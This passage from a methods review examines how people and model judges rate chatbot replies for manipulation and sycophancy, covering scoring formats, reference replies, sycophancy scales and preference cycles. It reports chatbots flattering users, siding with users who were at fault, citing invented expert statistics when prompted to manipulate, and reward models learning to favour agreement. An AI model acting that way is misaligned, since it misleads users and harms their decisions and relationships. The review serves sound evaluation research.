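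The type of scale also affects alpha. In a small check by Shen and colleagues, people who rated 17 conversations from 1 to 5 gave the same score only 35% of the time, yet alpha was 0.61. On an ordered scale, alpha can count the difference between a 3 and a 4 as a minor disagreement, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no question.

### The same replies in both formats

A fair test would have people both rate and compare the same chatbot replies for manipulation. No published study appears to have done this.

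*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional intelligence, is probably the closest. Eleven people held 200 conversations with chatbots. After each conversation, they answered yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's behaviour at each turn and then compared different versions of its reply. Agreement was higher on the yes-or-no questions (kappa of 0.38 to 0.51) than on the comparisons (−0.02 to 0.23). But the two formats asked about different things. The answer to a yes-or-no question such as whether a reply offered advice is close to a matter of fact, while a preference between replies is partly a matter of taste.

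In research on visual beauty, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found the opposite. Annotators' rankings correlated with the group's overall ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated single items. One reason may be that they used the 5-point scale differently. Some gave the lowest or highest score to 10% of items, and others to as many as 81%.

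Eshuijs and colleagues did have model judges score the same replies in both formats. They measured the judges' performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen provoked reply a higher manipulation score than a randomly chosen plain one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On replies written by Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1 reached 0.83 when it scored each reply alone and 0.90 when it scored the two replies side by side, in both orders to reduce order effects.

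### Giving a model judge something to compare with

A company that monitors a chatbot usually has only the reply it sent, with no plain version to set beside it. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore gave the judge their more honest alternative as a reference. They compared this with two simpler references for replies by Gemma-2-2B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| What the judge saw with the reply | AUC |
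|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.846 |
| A second reply to the same prompt | 0.778 |
| A reply to the same prompt with a request to be objective and honest | 0.876 |
| The more honest alternative | 0.911 |

Showing the judge a random second reply made its judgments worse, probably because a second reply to a manipulative prompt is likely to be manipulative too, which makes the first look normal. A reference reply helps only if it shows what an honest answer to the same question would look like.

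In one example, a user asked whether a "growth mindset" was the key to professional success. The provoked reply cited a survey in which 92% of experts supposedly called it crucial. GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest judge in the study, rated this reply 2 out of 10 for manipulation when it was shown alone and 7 when it was shown with an honest alternative.

The example is not typical of that judge, though. Over the whole set, the reference made GPT-4.1 nano worse at detecting manipulation. The results for sycophancy, where the models commented on poems that users sometimes said they liked, were the other way round:

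| Judge | Manipulation, no reference | Manipulation, honest reference | Sycophancy, no reference | Sycophancy, honest reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.813 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.848 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.846 | 0.911 | 0.957 | 0.907 |

The flattery in the poem replies was fairly obvious, so GPT-4.1 recognised nearly all of it without a reference, and adding one could help only a little. The weaker judge missed much more, and a reference did help it. On manipulation, a reference improved GPT-4.1's judgements mainly on the 65 of 360 pairs that it had ranked wrongly without one. GPT-4.1 nano improved a little on the pairs it had ranked wrongly but got much worse on those it had ranked correctly, where its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.79.

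Some of the improvement on the difficult pairs would have occurred anyway, because Eshuijs and colleagues selected pairs the judge had got wrong, and results on such pairs tend to look better on a second attempt. The overall gain for GPT-4.1 doesn't depend on this selection, though. Anyone who wants to use reference replies should first test them with the judge and task they plan to use.

The reference may also draw a judge's attention to style instead of manipulation. None of the provoked replies contained the words "I am an AI", but 88 of the 520 honest alternatives to them did. A judge could learn to treat a missing disclaimer as a sign of manipulation. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate honesty from this kind of style.

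All these AUC values measure how well a judge can tell which replies were written under an instruction to manipulate, which is different from how well it agrees with people. The model judge that Akbulut and colleagues used to detect eight manipulative tactics had an accuracy of 95% on clear cases labelled by experts, but only 57% when they checked it against other human responses. The 57% figure isn't a simple error rate, because it reflects disagreement among people as well as errors by the model.

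### Comparing replies to different questions

The annotators in Eshuijs and colleagues' study compared replies only with other replies to the same question, so their choices produced 130 unconnected rankings. The most manipulative reply about sleep supplements might be milder than the least manipulative one about investing, and no one could tell from the data.

To find out which of two chatbots is more manipulative, researchers only need to give both the same questions and count how often raters pick each one. But to find the worst replies in a large collection, or to apply one threshold to all of them, they need a common scale, which requires comparing replies to different questions.

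Such comparisons are harder because the questions themselves affect the choice. A slight exaggeration about a cancer treatment may seem worse than crude pressure to buy a phone case, simply because more is at stake. Raters may also have to weigh different kinds of manipulation against each other, such as flattery against a hidden fact. The Bradley-Terry model can describe the first problem if each question adds its own effect:

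P(reply 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(m₁ − m₂) + (q₁ − q₂)])

Here m₁ and m₂ measure how manipulative the two replies are, and q₁ and q₂ are the effects of their questions. These effects cancel only when both replies answer the same question. If a medical question adds 0.8, judges will pick a reply to it as more manipulative than an equally manipulative reply about a phone case 69% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry analysis would then give the medical reply too high a manipulation score.

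Researchers could estimate the effects of the questions by also comparing the plain replies with one another. If raters consistently find the plain medical reply worse than the plain reply about the phone case, the difference probably comes from the questions. This works only if the plain replies are equally free of manipulation, and the false dichotomies in Eshuijs and colleagues' data show they may not be.

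Connecting the rankings for 130 questions takes at least 129 comparisons between replies to different questions. Errors add up along a long chain of comparisons, so it would be better to compare replies to every question with a few benchmark replies. With ten judgments per question, each benchmark would require about 1,300 comparisons. Asking raters an anchor question about every reply would also connect the rankings, if the raters used similar thresholds.

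When replies are scored one at a time, every score is on the same scale, but the same score may mean different things for different questions. When GPT-4.1 scored replies without a reference, its AUC averaged 0.893 within the nine kinds of manipulation and was 0.846 when Eshuijs and colleagues pooled them. The judge probably gave higher scores to some kinds than to others, so a plain reply of one kind could score above a provoked reply of another. With the honest alternative as a reference, the gap was slightly smaller (0.946 and 0.911).

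Human raters could also compare the chatbot's reply to each question with an honest reply and rate how much more manipulative the chatbot's is. This would largely cancel out the effect of the question, and a score of 0 would mean "no more manipulative than an honest answer". However, the scale would depend on the quality of the honest replies, so someone would first have to check each of them for manipulation.

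## Chatbot replies judged for sycophancy

Raters who look for manipulation often have to guess at a hidden aim. Dictionaries also define sycophancy by its aim, as insincere praise meant to gain an advantage. AI researchers can't observe a model's motives, so they have mostly dropped that part of the definition and look only at what a chatbot writes. But they disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

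### Three behaviours with one name

A chatbot might give a student a correct answer, then back down when the student insists it is wrong. Researchers can check this kind of sycophancy against the facts. The chatbot might also call the student's weak essay brilliant, much like the comments on poems that Eshuijs and colleagues used to test model judges. If the student describes a quarrel with a flatmate, the chatbot might reply that the student did nothing wrong. No correct answer exists in this case, but the reply protects the student's self-image, which researchers call social sycophancy.

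*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers. Of these, 44 deal with open agreement with a user's factual or logical error, only 12 with open praise, and one with subtler deference, such as lowering the standard for a user's work. The choice of definition can reverse a result. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give in when users dispute a fact, but as the least sycophantic on a test of social sycophancy. Different sycophantic behaviours also affect people differently. In an experiment the review cites, validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their opinions more extreme.

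Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18. The average of all 106 had a reliability of 0.96. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a panel of three experts would have a reliability of about 0.40, and reaching 0.80 would take 18 experts.

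The experts generally counted agreement with a user's views as sycophantic, whether the chatbot agreed openly or left out the other side. They counted behaviour directed at the user as a person only if it was open. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deferential language averaged 0.21, close to neutral.

Ye and colleagues take the figure of 0.18 as evidence that experts draw the boundary in different places. The figure is also lower because an expert who rates everything one point higher than the others counts as disagreeing with them. The researchers lowered it further by reversing the scores for nine behaviours that describe good conduct, such as correcting a user's error, which probably pulled the averages for the 24 behaviours closer together.

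### Preferring a reply and finding it flattering

In a paired comparison, raters can pick the reply they prefer or the reply that flatters the user more. Picking the more flattering reply means judging one property, while a preference is an overall verdict in which flattery can count in a reply's favour.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the early evidence that it does. They used a public dataset from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. For each pair, the researchers recorded 23 features, including how truthful the replies were and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

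P(reply 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + b₂₃d₂₃))

Each d is the difference between the two replies on one feature, and each b is that feature's weight. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Suppose agreeing with the user has a weight of 0.6 and accuracy a weight of 0.4. A reply that endorses the user's mistake will beat one that corrects it 55% of the time, and a reward model trained on these choices will learn to score the mistaken reply higher.

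Later work suggests that the effect is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses the same dataset and two others. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate and therefore not sycophantic.

Experiments show more directly that people can prefer sycophantic advice that is bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the community had agreed that the writer was at fault.

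Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who considered hypothetical conflicts or discussed one from their own lives with an AI. After a single interaction with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still trusted and preferred the sycophantic AI.

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that, for the hypothetical conflicts, sycophancy raised participants' ratings of the reply's quality by 0.63 points and their willingness to return by 0.82. It also raised their conviction that they were right by 2.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34. A developer who looked only at quality ratings and willingness to return would conclude that the sycophantic version was better.

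### Preference does not keep rising with flattery

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 people make ten decisions each, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In about two-thirds of the decisions, they then talked to a chatbot before making their final choice. Half of these chatbots had an ordinary prompt, and the other half had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

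Participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings because the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of its arguments supported the participant's leaning. People may prefer moderate validation to none or a great deal.

If so, a preference question can't even rank replies by flattery. A cold reply and a gushing one might each win half of their comparisons and get the same score, although they are at opposite ends of the flattery scale.

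### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Researchers can instead ask raters about sycophancy itself. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed eight statements for this purpose in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* and tested them with 877 people in three studies. They drew nine possible components of sycophancy, such as flattery, hedging and insincerity, from dictionary definitions and earlier research. With some help from ChatGPT, they then wrote 30 candidate statements, ten of which were reversed so that agreement indicated less sycophancy.

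In the first study, 291 people each read one of 16 conversations about stress and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on every statement. Factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, suggested three groups. The researchers kept the statements that clearly belonged to only one group. They dropped the statements about sincerity, which had no consistent relationship with the others, even though insincerity is central to most dictionary definitions of sycophancy.

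The statements about disagreement were no use at first, because these chatbots hardly ever disagreed with anyone. For the second study, Rehani and colleagues therefore chose conversations in which the chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Another 291 people rated 16 statements, of which eight remained in the final scale:

- Uncritical agreement has three statements, about supporting the user's viewpoint, disagreeing with it (reversed) and questioning the user's assumptions (reversed).
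- Obsequiousness has three, about excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement has two, about enthusiasm for the conversation and for engaging with the user.

The third study tested these three groups with 295 new people and different conversations. Three groups fitted the answers significantly better than a single group, although one measure of fit was slightly outside the usual limit.

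The sycophantic chatbots scored 4.09 on the whole scale in the second study, compared with 2.70 for the challenging ones. A single comparison question would probably have identified the same chatbots as more sycophantic. However, it could not have shown how differently the three parts relate to other impressions of the chatbot:

| Part of the scale | Correlation with perceived empathy, second study | Third study | Correlation with trust, second study | Third study |
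|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale | 0.32 | 0.24 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09 | −0.06 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Raters trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more. These two parts of the sycophancy scale cancel out, so the overall score is almost unrelated to trust. A researcher with only that score could easily conclude that sycophancy has nothing to do with trust.

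Rehani and colleagues worry that the empathy people want from a chatbot may be what makes it sycophantic. The explanation may be partly more harmless, because excitement has the strongest link with empathy, and enthusiasm about a conversation is not obviously sycophantic. The challenging chatbots scored almost as high on excitement as the sycophantic ones (3.51 and 3.93). But uncritical agreement is also linked with empathy, so the worry doesn't depend on excitement alone.

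All the participants judged someone else's conversation. Rehani and colleagues point out that people may not notice when they are being flattered, so users might give different answers about their own chatbot.

### Model raters and the halo effect

Rehani and colleagues also had three language models rate the full collection of 838 conversations. Their paper names the versions inconsistently, so it is unclear exactly which models they used. The table shows how many points higher the sycophantic chatbots scored than the challenging ones:

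| Part of the scale | People, second study | People, third study | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 | 1.19 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Excitement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |

The models' ratings separated the two kinds of chatbot more sharply than people's did, which Rehani and colleagues count in the models' favour. But on excitement, people's ratings of the two kinds differed only slightly, while the models' differed by about two points. This may be a halo effect, in which a general impression of each chatbot influenced the models' ratings on every statement. People rated only a small part of the collection, so the choice of conversations may explain some of this fivefold gap, but probably not all of it.

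A researcher relying on these model ratings would have eight answers per conversation but little more information than one answer provides. The three parts of the scale are useful only if the judge can distinguish between them.

### Five levels of validation

For *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies to people in conflicts at work or in their personal lives. It wrote them at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. An affirmative reply is politely supportive, while a hyper-sycophantic one glorifies the user's point of view.

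About 1,000 people rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six statements. These covered whether the AI told them what they wanted to hear, shared their view, took their side just to please them, exaggerated its praise, validated their perspective too much, and would have agreed with them even if they had clearly been in the wrong. They also rated the AI's trustworthiness, competence and warmth.

People rated replies designed to be more sycophantic as more sycophantic. The increase was especially large between affirmative and sycophantic replies, so people seem to distinguish ordinary support from excessive support. Trust and perceived competence peaked at the neutral or affirmative level and then fell. Warmth usually peaked at the affirmative level, but in conflicts about personal relationships it rose again for hyper-sycophantic replies.

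Comparing replies for sycophancy alone could also have ordered the five levels and estimated the distances between them, but it would not have shown that trust begins to fall at about the point where support turns into flattery. This pattern is good evidence of validity, because a scale that measured only friendliness would probably have risen and fallen with warmth.

The six statements behaved as a single factor, while those of Rehani and colleagues formed three. The replies may partly explain this, because agreement, praise and deference all increase together from one of Yu and Rau's levels to the next. Ratings of statements about them will therefore rise together even if people see them as different things. Neither study deliberately included a chatbot that praises users while disagreeing with them, or one that agrees coldly. Such replies should be possible, since Ye and colleagues cite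 work in which researchers adjusted a model's agreement and praise separately.

Yu and Rau also asked four language models to rate the same replies 100 times each. The models reproduced the order of the five levels but used the scale differently from people. Their answers to the six statements were almost perfectly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely the answers to several statements go together) above 0.99, though the results for excitement are a reason for some caution about this consistency.

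### A written rule for justified agreement

Both questionnaires can penalise a chatbot for agreeing with a user who is right. If a user correctly says that the Earth is warming and the chatbot supports this view without questioning it, the chatbot gets a high score for uncritical agreement.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule to prevent this. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has expressed or implied a belief or preference (the cue), the reply moves towards it (the shift), and this makes the reply less accurate, independent or complete (the loss). In one example, a user complains that an adviser is overreacting and asks whether the introduction to a paper is ready for a top conference. The reply is acceptable if the chatbot praises the introduction's strengths but suggests another check, and sycophantic if the chatbot calls the adviser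 too cautious and says no revision is needed.

Three annotators applied the rule to 48 invented interactions:

| Judgment | Pairs of annotators who agreed | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | 80.6% | 0.46 |
| Shift | 83.3% | 0.64 |
| Loss | 87.5% | 0.72 |
| Final label | 86.1% | 0.67 |

Surprisingly, the annotators agreed least on whether there was a cue, which sounds like the easiest judgment. This is partly because most of the interactions contained one, which lowers alpha. The figures imply a chance agreement of about 64% for the cue and 55% for the loss. If chance agreement had been 55% for both, alpha for the cue would have been about 0.57, still the lowest of the three. Annotators may also have found it hard to decide whether a user had implied a belief.

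Because Li and colleagues asked for separate judgments instead of a single one about sycophancy, they can see this problem and which part of their instructions to improve. The agreement between annotators is hard to generalise because two of the three co-wrote the paper, and the researchers had written 14 of the interactions as clear cases of sycophancy. They describe the exercise as a pilot.

### Checking a model's ratings against research assistants

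Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy partly by counting arguments. They listed 201 arguments for and against the options in their 30 decision tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 then read all 10,019 conversations and marked which arguments the chatbot had raised. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and the extra-sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated each conversation from 1 to 9 for how much the chatbot agreed with the participant and for how much it flattered them.

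To check these judgments, the researchers hired four research assistants, who answered the same questions about 160 of the conversations. Two assistants judged each conversation.

| Judgment | Model and an assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chatbot raised a consideration (matching answers) | 79% | 73% |
| Flattery (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Agreement (correlation) | 0.30 | 0.42 |

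A model can match people's ratings better than people match one another's if its ratings are less noisy than theirs. Noise in the assistants' ratings limits the model's correlation with them to about 0.47 for flattery, so its 0.45 is close to the maximum. For agreement, the model reached only 0.30 against a limit of about 0.65. The model's ratings may reflect a different meaning of "agreement" from the assistants', although the gap between its 0.30 and the assistants' 0.42 correlation with one another is small enough that it could be chance.

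The model also gave higher ratings overall. For the ordinary chatbot, it gave an average of 7.5 for agreement and 6.3 for flattery, while the assistants gave 5.8 and 5.4. A flattery rating of 5 meant neither flattering nor critical. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the ordinary chatbot was flattering in all 30 tasks, but this relies on the model's ratings, and the assistants might have rated some tasks at 5 or below. The model and the assistants found a similar difference in flattery between the ordinary and extra-sycophantic chatbots (0.6 and 0.7 points). The difference between the two chatbots is therefore more certain than how flattering either of them is.

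Keeping the three measures separate also showed that they related differently to people's decisions. In the ordinary conversations, people stuck more closely to their initial leaning when the chatbot raised more supporting arguments or agreed with them more. Flattery made no clear difference once the analysis included the other two. A sycophantic chatbot also did not necessarily make decisions more extreme. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than making the decision without a chat.

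### Marking which of two replies shows more of a trait

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compare replies directly on individual traits. Their software uses a language model to judge which of two replies to the same prompt shows more of a trait. The model can also answer "both" or "neither". The standard list has 40 traits, including complimenting the user's question, agreeing more with the user and agreeing even when the user is factually wrong. The model labels each trait separately, so praise and agreement stay distinct.

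The software summarises how strongly a chatbot shows a trait relative to others:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picked one reply over the other. Kappa (κ) measures how often that reply came from the chatbot in question, corrected for a chance level of 50%. For a chatbot that appears in every pair, the formula reduces to

strength = (pairs where its reply shows more − pairs where the other reply shows more) / all pairs

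The strength is the share of pairs in which one chatbot is more flattering minus the share in which its rival is. It has the same form as the simple score in best-worst scaling. If chatbot X is more flattering in 160 of 1,000 pairs, its rival is more flattering in 40, and the other 800 are ties, the strength is (160 − 40)/1,000, or 0.12.

If the model had to choose a winner every time, it might split the 800 ties evenly. X would then win 560 pairs and lose 440, and the strength would still be 0.12. But that result suggests that X is always slightly more flattering than its rival. In the original labels, X rarely differs from its rival but is usually worse when it does. Allowing ties preserves this distinction if researchers report both relevance and strength.

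The strength score also treats "both" and "neither" alike, even though flattery is rare if most ties are "neither" and common if most are "both". Reporting them separately would give some idea of the absolute level of flattery, much as an anchor question does.

Findeis and colleagues also compared the trait labels with people's preferences in 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. People most clearly favoured structured formatting (0.17), longer replies (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). None of the sycophancy traits was among the top five. A high preference score is therefore weak evidence of flattery.

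The researchers compared newer models with GPT-4o and found that the Claude, GPT and Gemini families had moved towards similar levels of complimenting the user. But a score near zero means only that a model resembles GPT-4o in this respect, and OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o for being too flattering.

### When raters have different definitions in mind

Paired comparisons don't resolve disagreements among raters about what sycophancy means. Suppose reply P gives in to a user's factual error without any praise, while reply Q keeps to the facts but calls the user a genius. Raters who think of sycophancy as giving in will pick P as more sycophantic, and those who think of it as flattery will pick Q. If the raters are evenly divided, the Bradley-Terry model gives both replies the same score, as it would if every rater had been unsure which to pick. If 70% think of sycophancy as giving in,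 P scores 0.85 points higher on the log-odds scale, but this gap reflects the mix of raters more than the replies themselves.

An overall rating of sycophancy has the same weakness. In either format, it helps to ask narrower questions, such as "Which reply gives in more on the facts?" and "Which reply praises the user more?" Raters can agree on the answers to both without agreeing on a definition of sycophancy.

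Paired comparison removes differences in how severely raters judge, which also contributed to the low agreement among Ye and colleagues' experts. If the same experts compared the 24 behaviours in pairs, their remaining disagreement would better measure how far their definitions of sycophancy differ.

None of these studies had people both rate and compare the same replies for sycophancy, so the evidence for either format is indirect. Rating replies on several statements is clearly more useful when the parts of sycophancy have different effects, as obsequiousness and excitement did on trust. It also works when there is only one reply to judge.

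A narrow comparison is likely to work better than a rating when two replies are both near the end of the scale. GPT-4 gave the sycophantic chatbots in Rehani and colleagues' collection an average of 4.98 out of 5 for obsequiousness. If a developer made one of those chatbots even more obsequious, its rating could hardly rise, but a judge who read the old and new replies side by side might still notice the change.

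## Choices that run in circles

When raters use different definitions, their combined choices among three or more replies can contradict one another. For example, most raters might find reply A more manipulative than B, B more manipulative than C, and C more manipulative than A.

Giving each reply a single score cannot reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The Bradley-Terry model assigns scores anyway. If each of the three results is a two-thirds majority, every reply wins half of its comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts that every pair will split evenly.

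### Where cycles come from

Suppose three chatbots answer the user who wants to cancel a subscription. Reply A mainly applies pressure, B mainly omits facts and C mainly invents credentials. The table shows how three raters order the replies, and how the replies compare on three features:

| Rater | Feature | Most | Middle | Least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Pressure | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | Omitted facts | B | C | A |
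| Rater 3 | Invented credentials | C | A | B |

Each rater is consistent and cares about the feature in the same row. But raters 1 and 3 put A above B, raters 1 and 2 put B above C, and raters 2 and 3 put C above A, so the majorities form a cycle. Ramon Llull noticed this problem in church elections in the 13th century, and Condorcet formalised it in 1785 (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*).

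One rater can produce the same cycle alone. Suppose the rater compares each pair of replies on all three features and picks the reply that is worse on more of them. A is worse than B on pressure and credentials, B is worse than C on pressure and omitted facts, and C is worse than A on omitted facts and credentials.

Careless choices can form cycles too. If a rater picks at random in all three pairs, two of the eight possible results are cycles, so a cycle occurs 25% of the time. Careful raters also produce cycles when the replies are close. With the Bradley-Terry probabilities from the earlier worked example (75%, 60% and 82%), a rater who judges each pair once will produce a cycle 16% of the time, even though each reply has a fixed score. Under this model, both directions of the cycle are equally likely, so if a rater's cycles mostly run in one direction, carelessness doesn't explain them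 well.

### Kendall's count

In 1940, the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith showed how to count the cycles in a full set of comparisons from the number of wins alone. If a judge has compared every pair of n items once, and the items have a₁, a₂, … aₙ wins, the number of cyclic triples is

d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

The formula works because every triple without a cycle contains exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with *a* wins beats both others in *a*(*a* − 1)/2 triples. Summing this over all items and subtracting the result from the total number of triples gives the number of cycles.

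Suppose the feature-counting rater also judges a harmless reply D, which loses to the other three. A, B and C then have two wins each and D has none. The first term is 4 · 3 · 7/12, or 7, and half the sum of the squared wins is 12/2, or 6, so there is one cycle.

Kendall's coefficient of consistency compares this count with the largest possible one:

coefficient = 1 − d/d_max

The maximum is n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number of items and n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number. For four replies it is 2, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. A value of 1 means there are no cycles.

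A coefficient is hard to interpret without the number of items. Four items contain four triples, and random choices would turn one of them into a cycle on average, giving a coefficient of 0.5. R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* includes a classic example in which a dog chose between six foods. Meat and chocolate won four times each, biscuit, pear and cheese twice each, and apple once. This gives five cycles out of a possible eight and a coefficient of 0.375, which the documentation describes as moderate consistency. Random choices among six foods would also produce five cycles on average. With 100 items, random choices would give a coefficient of about 0.03.

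### Consistency in people who change their minds

Kendall's count uses one choice per pair. When people judge the same pair repeatedly and don't always answer alike, researchers need a definition of consistency that uses probabilities. There are two common ones:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.
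- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. If A beats C 65% of the time, the choices satisfy the weak condition but violate the strong one, which requires at least 75%. The order is still A, B, C, but the distance from A to C no longer equals the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

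The Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's Case V always satisfy both conditions, but Thurstone's full law can violate strong transitivity when an item is very ambiguous. For example, if C's perceived value varies three times as much as that of A or B, the full law predicts from the same two results that A beats C only 71% of the time. A violation of strong transitivity may therefore mean only that some items are more ambiguous than others, and doesn't prove that items need more than one score.

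*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests both conditions on choices that a model called JEV made about political science material. Weak transitivity held in 98% of 11,841 triples and strong transitivity in 80%. JEV's rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the distances between its scores.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles that carelessness could not explain. The first of his five gambles paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before but had a slightly better chance of winning, and the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Participants saw the payoff as a number but the probability only as a black sector on a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge.

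Tversky expected people to ignore these small differences and choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff. But the difference in probability between the first and last gambles would be too large to ignore, so people would pick the safer one. Their choices would then form a cycle.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Each judged every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student picked the higher payoff 75% to 85% of the time when the gambles were neighbours, but picked the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and the violations were significant on Tversky's test for five of them.

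In a second experiment, 15 of 36 students passed a similar screening and then chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Their choices formed cycles in 31% of triples, compared with the 20% expected if choices varied but satisfied weak transitivity. None of the students had noticed the cycles, and a few denied them until they saw the record.

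A rater of chatbot replies could easily choose like this. A rater who cares most about honesty might ignore small differences in it and pick the pushier reply, but pick the more honest reply when the other is far more misleading. Tversky also proved a more general result. When people compare items on three or more features and add up the differences, they are sure to avoid cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. Counting the features on which a reply is worse breaks this rule, because a tiny difference counts as much as a huge one.

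These experiments show that cycles can occur but don't measure how common they are. Tversky acknowledged that he chose the participants and gambles to produce cycles. His statistical test was also flawed. A 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne found that only one participant's violation of transitivity was significant.

### Consistent orders that change from day to day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, made a more basic objection. The three orders in the table above could belong to one person on three different days. That person would be consistent at every moment and still choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A violation of weak stochastic transitivity therefore doesn't show that anyone's preferences are circular.

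A mixture of consistent orders can't produce every pattern, however. If someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, at least one of these fails at most 20% of the time, so they must rank A above C at least 80% of the time. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If all three majorities are two-thirds, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the most the rule allows. If all three were 75%, the sum would be 1.25, and no mixture of consistent orders could produce the cycle. For the rater who counts features and always makes the same choices, the sum is 2.

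Regenwetter and colleagues applied this rule to Tversky's data. Six of the eight participants broke it, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. They then ran a similar experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using three sets of five gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, 23 obeyed the rule exactly, and only two, both from the same student, broke it significantly.

This is good evidence that varying but consistent preferences could explain most of the data, but weaker evidence that they do, because the rule is easy to satisfy. Someone choosing at random would satisfy it, since they would pick each gamble half the time and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. One student in the new experiment fitted the rule perfectly while producing 49 cycles in 200 triples, almost exactly the 50 expected from coin tosses. The test also assumes that a person draws a preference order at random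 for every choice. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this assumption with another approach.

Regenwetter and colleagues also warn against judging consistency by the number of cycles. Reversing a single choice in a perfect order of 102 items creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart, but 100 if they are the first and the last. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoids this problem by counting the fewest choices that would have to change to make the order consistent, which is one in both cases.

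Later studies have not settled the question. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted a version of Tversky's feature-by-feature model to six replications of his task and found that many people predictably violated weak transitivity. Those violations alone can't rule out the possibility that people ranked the options consistently at any one time but changed their ranking between choices. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of lotteries in which the first will usually pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. For some of these sets, cycles were the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on variable but consistent preferences.

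### Cycles in the choices of language models

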